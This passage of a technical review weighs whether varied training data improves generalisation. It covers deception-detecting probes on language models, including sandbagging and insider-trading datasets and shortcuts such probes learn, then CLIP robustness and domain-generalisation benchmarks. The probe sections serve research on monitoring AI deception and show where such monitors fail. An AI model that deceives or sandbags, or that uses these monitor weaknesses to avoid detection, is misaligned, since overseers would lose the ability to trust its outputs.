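c = (s/z) · √((1 + z²/4) / (1 + s²/4)),

and as z grows, this approaches s/√(4 + s²). Solving for s gives s = 2c/√(1 − c²), and therefore

AUROC ≈ Φ(√2 · c/√(1 − c²)).

| Mahalanobis cosine c | AUROC from the formula | Straight line 0.5 + c/√π |
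|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

The formula agrees with the paper's two main results, which give AUROC and c as functions of s. The paper's proof is slightly more general because it allows the two classes to have different covariances and uses their average. AUROC and c are both S-shaped functions of s, and their curves are similar enough that plotting one against the other gives a nearly straight line. The line has the same slope for every target, so one line can fit all the pairs.

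The follow-up by Ying and colleagues also tests when the linear fit gets worse. R² fell from 0.98 to 0.83 when the within-class covariance replaced the full covariance, and to 0.79 when the reference was the difference between the class averages instead of a fitted probe. In simulations with poorly separated classes, each target had its own slope, and a single line reached an R² of only 0.67.

Unequal classes also distort the measure. By the paper's formula for unequal classes, a probe with s = 2, which gives an AUROC of 0.92, has c = 0.71 if half the target examples are deceptive and about 0.20 if 1% are. Deception is presumably rare in real use, so the cosine would have to be computed on a balanced sample.

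The paper reports z above 20 for every dataset, which would justify the approximation for large z. These values are probably inflated, because the paper computes them from the same examples it uses to estimate C and δ, and some datasets have far fewer examples than the activations have dimensions. The role-play dataset has 371 examples, while each activation has 8,192 dimensions. A separation of 20 would mean practically no errors on new data, but the paper's reported minimum in-distribution AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to a separation of about 2.3.

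### The reference probe already contains the answer

Computing the Mahalanobis cosine requires a probe trained on labelled target data. Anyone with those labels can measure the first probe's AUROC on the target directly, so the cosine saves little work. Like the cross-learning score, it explains transfer but cannot predict it for an unlabelled target.

In the formula, c approaches s/√(4 + s²) when the classes are well separated, which is also the correlation between a probe's scores and the true labels in a balanced dataset. The reference probe's scores then carry nearly the same information as the labels. An R² of 0.98 therefore shows that two measures of success on the target agree, and it is not comparable to the much lower figures for distances that use only unlabelled data. The follow-up by Ying and colleagues suggests replacing the reference with a direction found without labels. If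 that direction were accurate, the cosine could forecast performance on the target, but the forecast would be misleading if the direction had picked up a shortcut in the target data.

The cosine is more useful for finding out why transfer fails. Ying and colleagues compared chat models with their base versions. For the 70B model, probes trained on fictional, logical, empirical and definitional statements detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version and 0.62 in the chat version. (This comparison used stronger regularisation than the main experiment, which may be why 0.62 is above the earlier 0.55.) The directions for factual truth and sycophancy were also further apart in the chat version. The factual statements were the same for both versions, so transfer depended on the model as well as the data, and a distance computed from the words of two datasets would not reflect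 the model's effect.

### One probe for all ten datasets

The jointly trained probe's success is weak evidence that diverse data helps on unseen conditions. Its test examples were new, but they came from the ten datasets it was trained on, so every test was in-distribution. It also had more training examples than any of the separate probes.

A joint probe can succeed without learning anything general. Suppose, for example, that each activation consists of three numbers. Lies and honest statements differ only in the first number in dataset A, only in the second in B, and only in the third in C, and the other numbers are always 0. A probe trained on A has the weights (1, 0, 0) and scores 0.5 on B. A probe trained on A and B together has the weights (1, 1, 0) and separates both perfectly, but it still scores 0.5 on C. Training on more datasets would only add more separate directions to the probe.

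Ying and colleagues conclude that general truth directions exist alongside specific ones. They found several orthogonal directions that each worked across all the datasets. But they also found several specific directions for each dataset, and mixtures of those could produce the same result. They raise this possibility after an experiment on an 8B model. Shifting the model's activations along most of the specific directions made it favour correct answers more strongly, while shifting them along the general direction made it favour correct answers less.

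The fair test is to train on nine datasets and test on the tenth. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, did something close to this with 49 datasets in 17 kinds of task. They held out three kinds of task, with eight datasets, and trained probes on the rest to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The probes were about 70% accurate on the held-out tasks, where guessing gives 50%. A probe trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, was 82.3% accurate on that dataset and 54.4% accurate on the eight held-out datasets. Fine-tuning the whole model on TruthfulQA did little better on those eight, at 56.5%.

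The number of training examples probably doesn't explain this gain, since Liu and colleagues found that about ten examples per dataset were enough for good results. But the comparison is with a single narrow dataset, and a larger collection of datasets is also more likely to include data that resembles the test data. By contrast, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) found in *Telling FIBS* that probes for detecting sabotage by AI agents improved with more training examples, but usually improved only a little with more kinds of data when the number of examples was fixed.

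### Thirty transfers between three deception datasets

A 2026 replication also used the three datasets from earlier work, on role-play, insider trading and sandbagging, to test probes on smaller models. The AI safety organisation Apollo Research had released labelled replies written by Llama-3.3-70B and reported AUROC values between 0.96 and 0.999 for its probes on that model. The replication ran the same replies through three Llama and two Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. For each model, it trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on the other two, giving 30 transfers (5 models × 3 training datasets × 2 test datasets).

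On new examples from the same dataset, the average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91, depending on the model. Across the 30 transfers, the average was 0.468, slightly worse than guessing. The worst transfer was from role-play to sandbagging, where all five models scored between 0.157 and 0.273. These probes separated honest from deceptive replies fairly well but in reverse, so flipping the sign would have raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.84. However, a developer needs target labels to know that the sign should be flipped. If the formula above applies, an AUROC of 0.157 corresponds to a Mahalanobis cosine of about −0.58.

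One likely cause is format, since the role-play data consists of free conversation and the sandbagging data of multiple-choice answers. Within the sandbagging data, detection was almost perfect even with the smallest model (AUROC of at least 0.99), which suggests a shortcut. The small models also only processed replies written by the 70B model, so the probes may have had little to do with any deception by the small models themselves. The 30 transfers cover only six ordered pairs of datasets, so they are weaker evidence than 30 independent tests would be. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar collapse on shifted data across Gemma 3 models, and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares deception probes trained with different prompts.

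### Components that transfer

A probe can fail to transfer even when its source data contains useful information. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained probes on the role-play data with Llama-3.1-8B, one of the five models in the replication. They then asked whether a probe limited to a few directions would transfer better. They chose from the first 100 principal components of the role-play activations, the directions along which these activations vary most.

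They chose components with a greedy search. Starting from none, they repeatedly added the component that most improved the AUROC on labelled target examples, and they measured the result on other target examples. The search used target labels only to pick components and always fitted the probe's weights to the role-play data. It settled on 8 to 15 components:

| Probe | Insider trading, report | Sandbagging |
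|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, all activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-play, 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the target, first 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

On a third dataset, in which the model confirms its account of the insider trading, the ordinary probe already scored 0.874, leaving little room for improvement.

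With the right components, a probe trained on role-play data did almost as well as one trained on target data. The components that mattered most to the ordinary role-play probe were not the ones that transferred. Picking the components that a target-trained probe weighted most didn't work either, and scored below chance on sandbagging. A component probably has to separate lies from honest replies in both datasets, and in the same direction, before weights from one dataset can work on the other.

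Like the Mahalanobis cosine, the greedy search needs target labels, so Yoo and Skapars tried a method without them. They showed a language model the role-play examples at the two extremes of each component and asked it how well the contrast would generalise. The 19 components with the top score in two runs closed 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the greedy search on the insider-trading reports, and 25% on sandbagging. This method comes closer to a forecast than the cosine does, but the evidence is from one model, one source dataset and two informative targets.

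Yoo and Skapars's ordinary probe scored 0.606 when trained on role-play and tested on sandbagging, while the replication found 0.157 for the same model and transfer. The replication took activations from a layer about a quarter of the way through the model. Yoo and Skapars used a layer about halfway through and rescaled the activations. Either choice could account for the difference. A distance between the two sets of texts would be the same in both cases, so it could not have predicted both scores.

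### Training data that breaks a shortcut

Von Klinski and colleagues identified one shortcut that lie detectors may learn, which is to detect whether a reply follows instructions instead of whether it is honest. Language models usually follow instructions, and in many training sets the honest replies are also the ones that comply. To separate the two, they built a test in which only the wrong answer obeyed the prompt. For example, one prompt asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the choice was between a correct answer in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets.

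All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4 on this test with Llama-3.3-70B, so they tended to rank the wrong answer as more truthful. The probe with the largest training set, 129,776 replies, scored 0.03. The exception scored 0.96 but did badly on other tests. A new probe, trained on simple facts about cities, Spanish vocabulary and chemical symbols, scored 1.00. Its training data included questions for which the prompt demanded the wrong answer, so a truthful reply had to disobey the prompt.

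That perfect score is not surprising, since the training data was designed to remove this shortcut. A harder test used replies to 15 personas, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, with true and false answers placed after the same persona prompt. The new probe scored 0.976, compared with 0.901 for the best earlier one. Its training data covered only three topics, so the improvement probably came from the added conflict between truth and compliance. A diversity measure such as the Vendi score is computed from the texts alone, without labels, so it would not reflect that conflict.

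Other shortcuts probably remain. On Gemma 4, an earlier probe that asks the model whether it has just lied scored almost perfectly on the compliance test and on two similar ones, but only 0.171 on the personas.

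## Image classifiers trained on web data: variety, quantity or resemblance to the test?

The probe studies compare a few dozen datasets at most. Image researchers can test the effect of varied training data on a much larger scale, because the web has hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. Most of this work concerns CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021.

CLIP consists of two networks, one that turns images into embeddings and one that does the same for text. Training with a contrastive loss on 400 million image-caption pairs teaches the networks to give matching images and captions similar embeddings, and mismatched ones dissimilar embeddings. To classify a photograph, CLIP embeds a sentence such as "a photo of a payphone" for each class and picks the class whose sentence embedding is closest to the photograph's, so it needs no labelled examples of the classes.

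The usual test is ImageNet, a collection of photographs of 1,000 kinds of animals and objects. Other test sets cover the same classes or a subset of them. ImageNet-V2 repeats the original collection procedure, ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches, ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions, and ObjectNet shows objects from unusual angles against unusual backgrounds. Even on ImageNet-V2, most ImageNet classifiers lose about 12 points of accuracy, and years of work on training methods had not changed that. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) report in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* that CLIP loses only 6 points.

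### Effective robustness

Models with higher accuracy on ImageNet usually have higher accuracy on the other test sets too, so raw OOD scores mostly reflect how good a model is in general. Taori and colleagues proposed a correction in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), which covers 204 models. They fitted a curve β that predicts a model's accuracy on the new test set from its accuracy on the original one, using only models without any special treatment for robustness. The effective robustness of a model f is the accuracy it has beyond that prediction:

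ρ(f) = acc_new(f) − β(acc_original(f)).

The curve becomes nearly a straight line once both accuracies go through the probit function, the inverse of the Φ that converted separations into AUROC for the truth probes. Miller and colleagues found this line for almost every pair of test sets in a large study of 2021. Suppose that ordinary models for a two-class problem follow a line with a slope of ½ on the probit scale. Here are four invented classifiers, with accuracies in per cent:

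| Classifier | Original test | New test | Prediction from the line | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary | 84.1 | 69.1 | 69.1 | 0 |
| B, ordinary but better | 97.7 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 0 |
| C, trained on other data | 84.1 | 78.8 | 69.1 | 9.7 |
| B, with 40% of its answers replaced by coin tosses | 78.6 | 70.5 | 65.4 | 5.1 |

A and B have different source drops, 15.0 and 13.6 points, but the same effective robustness. Like the target drop, effective robustness also removes the effect of the new test set's difficulty, which affects the baseline models too.

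The last row shows a weakness of effective robustness. Random guessing is as accurate on a new test set as on the original, so making a good classifier worse can raise its effective robustness. Taori and colleagues therefore added relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the new test set that an intervention causes. For the coin tosses it is 70.5 − 84.1 = −13.6 points. A useful intervention should raise both effective and relative robustness.

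Training a model on a random subset of the same data moves it along the line but not off it. So the number of training examples can't explain why a model is above the line, at least if it was trained in a single stage.

### Lines that slope downwards

Effective robustness assumes that classifiers with better accuracy on the original test also have better accuracy on the new one. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports cases where better accuracy on one goes with worse accuracy on the other. Its main example is Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which classifiers look for tumours. The new test images come from a hospital absent from the training data.

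Researchers took ten networks that differed only in their random starting point. They retrained the last layer of each from ten new random starts, for one to ten passes over the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. They trained about 24,000 more with a penalty that pushed classifiers to rely on different features. Among classifiers built on the same network, those with the highest accuracy on the hospitals in the training data often had lower accuracy on a new hospital. Four of five other datasets also showed an inverse pattern to some extent.

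A shortcut, such as the hospital in the pneumonia study, can produce this result. Training improves both scores up to a point, after which the classifier improves on familiar data by relying on the shortcut.

Teney and colleagues also explain why earlier studies missed the pattern. When they kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the downward slopes gave way to a vertical band, with nearly equal in-distribution accuracy and very different OOD accuracy. Fitting a line to whichever models are available can therefore hide a trade-off. The results on ImageNet and its relatives are less vulnerable to this problem because they rest on hundreds of models, but a new medical dataset may not show the same upward trend.

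### Five possible causes

Fang and colleagues listed five differences that could explain CLIP's effective robustness: the size of its training set, the distribution its images come from, the captions used in training, the sentences used at test time, and the contrastive loss. They ruled out size because earlier work had found that models trained on random subsets stay on the line, and they tested three of the others directly.

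To isolate the effect of the captions, the researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training images. They then trained models on these images, some with the captions, in the manner of CLIP, and others with the class labels. When accuracy on unseen conditions was plotted against accuracy on ImageNet, both kinds fell on roughly the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP. The caption models were weak, with at most 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet and about 3% on the sketches, and differences in robustness are hard to detect between weak models because all the lines meet at random guessing. But a model trained on fixed sentences containing the class name reached 50.5% on ImageNet and showed no extra robustness either.

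Fang and colleagues also tried the reverse, training on CLIP's kind of images with almost no language. CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs, show effective robustness. The researchers first trained a network on the images alone, then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million images whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. It reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the OOD tests. A CLIP model trained on all the images and captions reached 37.9% and 19.9%, so the two were about equally robust.

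The researchers tried more than a hundred variations of the test-time sentences, some with random words around the class name. Any gain in effective robustness came from lower accuracy, as with the coin tosses above. Models trained with contrastive methods on ImageNet's images gained little or no effective robustness.

After ruling out other explanations for CLIP's robustness, Fang and colleagues credited the greater diversity of its training distribution. Their experiments support the weaker claim that something about the images matters. Training distributions also differ in quality, mix of classes and resemblance to the test sets, and a process of elimination cannot separate these from diversity. Fang and colleagues did not measure the diversity of ImageNet, YFCC or any other dataset, and few later studies of CLIP have done so. Researchers have usually inferred diversity from where the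 images came from. This is a rough guide, since a large part of ImageNet comes from Flickr, as YFCC does. Annotators selected ImageNet's pictures to match a list of classes, whereas YFCC's filter only required an English title or description.

### Amount of data before fine-tuning

In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) trained networks on general images (pre-training), then fine-tuned them to recognise 182 species in iWildCam, a set of 129,809 photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. They tested the networks on new photographs from the same cameras and on photographs from cameras absent from training. When accuracy on the unseen cameras is plotted against accuracy on the familiar ones, networks pre-trained on ImageNet lie on a clearly higher line than networks trained on the wildlife photographs alone.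 The researchers changed one property of the pre-training data at a time to see which changes would move that line.

| Property of the pre-training data | Change | Effect on effective robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of images | Smaller random subsets of ImageNet or iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs | Fell steadily; 25,000 images still helped a lot, 5,000 hardly at all |
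| Fineness of the labels | 1,000 ImageNet classes merged into 232, 85, 37, 17 or 5 | Fell a little at 232 and again at 17; still above no pre-training at 5 |
| Subject | 600 classes of objects or 400 classes of animals, about 600,000 images each | None, although the final task has only animals |
| Number of classes | Four times as many classes with a quarter of the images in each | None |
| Variety within a class | Images from 4, 8 or 12 subclasses of each broad class | None |

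The experiment in the last row came closer than any other in the CLIP-era studies up to 2023 to varying diversity directly. It used broad classes such as "bird" or "furniture" and kept the total number of images the same, so a class with four subclasses had three times as many images of each as a class with twelve. Cutting the variety to a third made no visible difference. Ramanujan and colleagues note that this cannot hold in the extreme, since a dataset that repeats one image would be useless, and they suspect that variety stops mattering above a certain level.

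Experiments with artificial images support the same conclusion. Pre-training on pictures of fractals helped much less than pre-training on the same number of photographs. With 150,000 images, pictures generated by Stable Diffusion worked as well as real ones. With about 1.2 million, they did slightly worse, perhaps because the generator tends to place one object in the middle of an uncluttered scene, so extra pictures add little that is new.

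The importance of quantity here seems to conflict with the earlier finding that size only moves models along the line. The second stage of training probably explains the difference. A network trained on 5,000 general images and then 129,809 wildlife photographs learns most of its features from the wildlife photographs, while one that starts with a million general images keeps more features from those. In a side experiment without fine-tuning, Ramanujan and colleagues trained CLIP models on 10, 50 and 100 million web images, and all three sizes gave about the same lines on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch.

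The wildlife result does not hold for every task. In tests between six styles of image, pre-training on ImageNet clearly raised the line for only one pair, from infographics to sketches. Merging ImageNet's labels into 232 classes removed the benefit for that pair, whereas on the wildlife photographs the benefit remained even with far coarser labels.

### Mixing six web sources

If CLIP's robustness came from the variety of its training sources, a mixture of web sources should do better than any single source. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested this with six sources, training CLIP models on 5 to 15 million images from each: YFCC, LAION and Conceptual Captions (both web pages), RedCaps (the discussion site Reddit), Shutterstock (stock photographs) and WIT (Wikipedia).

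No source was the most robust on every test set. On ImageNet-V2, all six gave about the same line. Shutterstock had the best accuracy on the sketches, and RedCaps had the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock did much better than the rest on ImageNet-R.

Nguyen and colleagues then combined YFCC and LAION. With 7.5 million images from each, the mixture's line lay between the lines for 15 million images from either source alone. Using all 30 million images gave the same line, and changing the proportions moved it smoothly from one source's line to the other's. Mixtures of more sources behaved the same way. Averaging the outputs of two models, each trained on a different source, also gave a result on the mixture's line, so a developer can estimate a mixture's robustness without training on it.

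They explain this with a simple model. Each class label y is 1 or −1, and each example is yθ plus noise, where the direction θ describes how the two classes differ in that dataset. A linear classifier trained on these examples points roughly along θ. On a test set with its own direction θ₁, its accuracy is Φ(k · ρ₁ · cos(θ₁, θ)), where ρ₁ describes how cleanly the test classes separate. The number k covers everything about the training run, including the number of examples and the noise in them. A second test set has the same k, so the slope of the line on the probit scale is

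slope = ρ₂ cos(θ₂, θ) / (ρ₁ cos(θ₁, θ)).

Mixing two training sets averages their directions. In this invented example, the test sets separate equally cleanly, and their directions are 0° for the original and 60° for the new one:

| Training data | Direction | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Source A | 0° | cos 60° / cos 0° = 0.50 |
| Source B | 30° | cos 30° / cos 30° = 1.00 |
| Equal mixture | 15° | cos 45° / cos 15° = 0.73 |

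Source B has the same accuracy on both tests, and adding A shifts it back towards the original test. The slope doesn't depend on the amount of training data or how scattered the examples are. It depends only on the angles between the training and test data, so effective robustness in this model comes from resemblance to the test data, not from spread. Real CLIP models are not two-class linear classifiers, but the calculation reproduces the in-between lines found in the experiments.

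Nguyen and colleagues conclude that sampling at random from every available source does not give a better dataset, and they recommend testing each source separately. That advice suits a developer who knows which distribution shift to expect. Without that knowledge, a developer can't tell whether Shutterstock or RedCaps is the right choice, and a mixture is still useful because it never performs as badly as the worst source alone.

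### Removing the images closest to the test

LAION-400M, an open collection of about 400 million web images with captions, is large enough to contain close matches for the images in any test set. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found that 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, while 0.04% had them in ImageNet's training set. CLIP's accuracy was 35% on sketches whose closest match in LAION had a similarity of 0.38, and 69% on sketches whose closest match had a similarity near 1.

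To find out how much of CLIP's success came from such matches, they made LAION no more similar to the test set than ImageNet is:

1. Embed every image with an existing CLIP model, and take the cosine between two embeddings as the similarity of the images.
2. For each test image, find the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and record the similarity. The full list of these values is what they call the similarity gap.
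3. For each test image, delete every LAION image that is more similar to it than the recorded value.
4. Add ImageNet's training images to what is left, so that both training sets have the same gap, and train CLIP from scratch.

If the nearest ImageNet picture to a test sketch of a cello has a similarity of 0.6, and LAION has pictures at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.55, the procedure removes the first two. The researchers used a version of LAION without duplicates, with about 200 million images. Removing the images too close to ImageNet-Sketch deleted 8.3 million of them, and the other training sets in the table follow the same rule:

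| Training set | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION and ImageNet, nothing removed | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| Without images too close to ImageNet-Sketch | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| Without images too close to ImageNet-R | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| Without images too close to any of six test sets | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

The pruned CLIP scored 68.3% on ImageNet and 44.8% on the sketches. Based on the trend among models trained on ImageNet, a model with that ImageNet score would be expected to reach only about 14% on the sketches. The pruned CLIP therefore had an effective robustness of about 31 points, so the closest matches removed from its training data accounted for only a small part of CLIP's advantage. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggested that the scale and diversity of the remaining data explained the rest, although they left the study of diversity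 to later work.

Another of their experiments is evidence against variety for its own sake. They deleted LAION images in the opposite order, starting with those least similar to the test set. Accuracy did not fall, and even rose slightly, until only 100 million of the 200 million images were left. A developer preparing for unknown conditions could not choose images to delete this way, because it requires the test images.

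### Removing a whole style

Pruning the pictures closest to a particular sketch leaves other sketches in the training data. The same group addressed this a year later in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, depending mainly on whether the picture kept its fine textures. They then trained domain classifiers on these labels and tuned them so that about 98% of the images they assigned to a group belonged there. This produced one set of 57 million natural images and another of 16 million renditions.

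According to the same classifiers, renditions still made up at least 6.4% of the pruned training set of 2023, or more than 11 million images, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. The similarity gap had been equal for both because it depends only on the nearest neighbour of each test image. A training set with one sketch at a similarity of 0.6 has the same gap as one with a million sketches at that level.

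The researchers then trained CLIP on the natural images alone and compared it with models trained on the same number of images of other kinds. They also removed images of the wrong style from the test sets. These are the average accuracies on five natural test sets and seven sets of renditions:

| 57 million training images | Natural tests | Rendition tests |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
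| Natural images, 13 million of them replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Classifiers trained without renditions were less than half as accurate on renditions as those trained on the random sample. On most of the rendition tests, this ratio stayed around 0.4 as the training set grew from 4 million to 57 million images, so more photographs did not make up for the missing style. Mayilvahanan and colleagues present this as a direct challenge to their 2023 result. Much of the robustness that researchers had credited to CLIP's diverse training data came from training on the test domain.

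The result does not show that resemblance to the test explains everything. On ObjectNet, ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A, which all contain photographs, the model trained on natural images was as robust as one trained on all of LAION. Variety of styles was unnecessary there, but variety among photographs may still have helped, and the study did not vary that. Models that started with more photographs also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

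### Sketches that the model never saw

A rendition in the training data can help in two ways. It may belong to the same style as the test, or it may teach the model that a dog is still a dog in a different style. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, separated the two by adding other styles while leaving out the one they tested. They started from photographs with captions and added images from DomainNet, a collection that shows the same classes as clipart, infographics, paintings, quick doodles and sketches. The training sets were of comparable size, and every model faced the same test, which was to classify sketches of certain classes:

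| Training data | Accuracy on the sketches |
|---|---|
| Photographs only | 19.5% |
| Photographs and the other four styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| Photographs, the other four styles and sketches of other DomainNet classes | 28.1% |
| Photographs, the other four styles and sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 36.9% |
| Photographs and all styles, including sketches of the tested classes | 44.3% |

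This is better evidence for variety than Fang and colleagues' argument by elimination, because Kempf and colleagues set the number of styles themselves. Adding variety without any sketches closed about 43% of the gap between the first row and the last. Closing the remaining 14 points required data from the test style. They found similar patterns with larger sets of photographs, other network designs and another version of the contrastive loss. Ordinary classifiers trained on labels also improved with more styles, though they stayed below CLIP.

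In the third row, training on sketches of only some DomainNet classes made the model slightly worse on sketches of the others. The model probably learned that a sketch always belongs to one of the classes it had seen as sketches, and those classes were among the possible answers in the test. Replacing these sketches with sketches of unrelated classes removed the misleading connection and added nearly 9 points. Both training sets contain the same number of styles, so counting styles would not predict this difference.

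When Kempf and colleagues added the five styles one after another, some raised accuracy a good deal, others had little effect and a few lowered it slightly. Adding variety did not work for doodles. A model that had trained on doodles of some classes recognised 50.7% of new doodles of those classes but only 1.7% of doodles of the others. Doodles activated different parts of the network from the other styles, which suggests that the model had learned them as a separate task. Variety therefore seems to help when the added data shares features with the test data, which is a form of closeness. The researchers did not compute a distance between styles before training, so their results do not show whether one could have predicted which styles would help.

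### Curation and architecture

*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) tests how much CLIP models rely on the background of a picture, a common shortcut. Models trained on DataComp-1B, a filtered web collection, relied on it less, and the choice of training data mattered as much as the size of the model. This indirectly supports the view of Nguyen and colleagues that data selection matters more than volume.

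*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares four CLIP models with the same architecture but different training sets. Training on a larger but less carefully controlled collection brought minimal benefit, and under some attacks a model trained on a 400-million-image subset did better than one trained on the larger collection. The attacks alter images deliberately to cause errors, so the result may not carry over to a new camera or style.

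One recent result challenges the claim by Fang and colleagues that the data explains nearly everything. *CLIMP* (2026) replaces the usual vision network in CLIP with one built on Mamba, a different architecture, and trains it on 12 million images. The Mamba model's accuracy averaged 35.2% over five altered versions of ImageNet, 2.0 points above the best conventional network trained on the same data. It also beat a CLIP model trained on 167 times as many images on ImageNet-O, which contains objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The 2.0-point gain is in raw accuracy, so part of it may be movement along the line. It is also small compared with the effect of training on renditions in the 2024 study, which was about 23 points on the rendition tests for models of the same size and design.

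## Training on more domains: benchmarks with a held-out domain

Kempf and colleagues added picture styles to CLIP's training data and tested the models on a style they had left out. Researchers in domain generalisation run the same kind of test on much smaller datasets. They train a classifier on several source domains, using no examples from the held-out domain, labelled or unlabelled. Usually they hold out each domain in turn, so a dataset with four domains gives four tests.

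The number of source domains is a crude measure of diversity. Researchers can count domains before seeing the test data, but the count is the same for two nearly identical domains as for two very different ones. It also doesn't measure the variation within each domain.

The baseline in this field is plain training, also called empirical risk minimisation, which pools the examples from all sources and minimises the average error. Researchers have developed many specialised methods to improve on it, for example by pushing the network towards features that look the same in every source. In 2020, the benchmark DomainBed showed that carefully tuned plain training matched or beat most of these methods for image classifiers.

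### One source against several

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, repeated that exercise for classifiers that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks and compared plain training with eight specialised methods under the same conditions. Three of their datasets allow a comparison between adding domains and changing the method:

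- EPIC-Kitchens has first-person videos of eight actions, such as cutting and pouring, from three kitchens.
- HAC has videos of seven actions, such as sleeping and running, by humans, animals and cartoon characters.
- HUST Motor has vibration and sound recordings of a motor in six states of health, from healthy to several kinds of fault, at four speeds.

The domains are kitchens in EPIC-Kitchens, types of actor in HAC and motor speeds in HUST Motor. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the test domains. "Several sources" means training on all the domains except the test domain, so two domains for EPIC-Kitchens and HAC and three for HUST Motor.

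| Dataset | Plain training, one source | Plain training, several sources | Gain from more sources | Further gain from the best specialised method | Trained on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-Kitchens | 51.25 | 59.78 | 8.53 | 5.09 | 71.05 |
| HAC | 61.54 | 68.93 | 7.39 | 2.02 | 92.81 |
| HUST Motor | 42.63 | 69.90 | 27.27 | 8.33 | 99.87 |

Training on more source domains helped more than using a better method on all three datasets. The figures for EPIC-Kitchens and HAC come from models that use video and sound, but the order is the same for the other three combinations of video, sound and optical flow (a record of how things move between frames). The comparison favours the specialised methods, because the table reports whichever of the eight scored best on the test. On HAC, the best method's gain of 2.02 points is about as large as the variation between training runs with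 different random starts.

The last column gives the reference score for the target drop. On average, models trained on one source scored 19.8 points below this reference on EPIC-Kitchens, 31.3 on HAC and 57.2 on HUST Motor. Adding sources recovered less than half of the loss on each dataset (43%, 24% and 48%, respectively).

### Variety or size?

Adding training domains in this comparison also added training data. The three kitchens supply 1,978, 3,245 and 4,871 clips, so two kitchens have on average twice as many clips as one. The same is true of HAC. HUST Motor has equally long recordings at every speed, so moving from one source to three tripled the data. The gains in the table therefore combine the effects of more variety and more data.

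The single-source scores only hint at which matters more, because there are just three comparisons per dataset. On EPIC-Kitchens, the larger of the two possible source kitchens gave the better score for every test kitchen, but on HAC the smaller source was better every time. For example, a model trained on 1,088 cartoon clips scored 72.7% on animals, while one trained on 1,387 human clips scored 66.7%.

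The gain also depends on which single source serves as the baseline. The table uses the average over all of them, including some very poor choices. On HUST Motor, the choice of source matters a great deal. The table below assumes that the numbering of the four domains follows the order of the speeds, as the scores suggest:

| Test speed | Worst single source | Best single source | All three other speeds |
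|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Hz | 18.0% (30 Hz) | 50.0% (10 Hz) | 42.3% |
| 10 Hz | 37.8% (30 Hz) | 58.3% (20 Hz) | 83.9% |
| 20 Hz | 12.0% (5 Hz) | 74.3% (30 Hz) | 76.3% |
| 30 Hz | 4.9% (5 Hz) | 80.2% (20 Hz) | 77.2% |

On HUST Motor, the best single source was always a speed next to the test speed. Compared with that source, training on three speeds gained only 4.2 points on average instead of 27.27. The same comparison leaves gains of 7.0 points on EPIC-Kitchens and 6.1 on HAC. Most of the advantage on HUST Motor therefore comes from avoiding a bad source. This still helps a developer who doesn't know the test speed in advance, since a model trained at 5 Hz and tested at 30 Hz does far worse than guessing.

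Pooling three sources beat the best single source at 10 Hz and 20 Hz, which lie between speeds in the training data, but did worse at 5 Hz and 30 Hz, which lie outside the training range. MOOSA, the best specialised method on this dataset, also gained most at 10 Hz and lost at 5 Hz, although it gained about one point at 30 Hz. Added domains seem to have helped mainly when the test domain lay between them.

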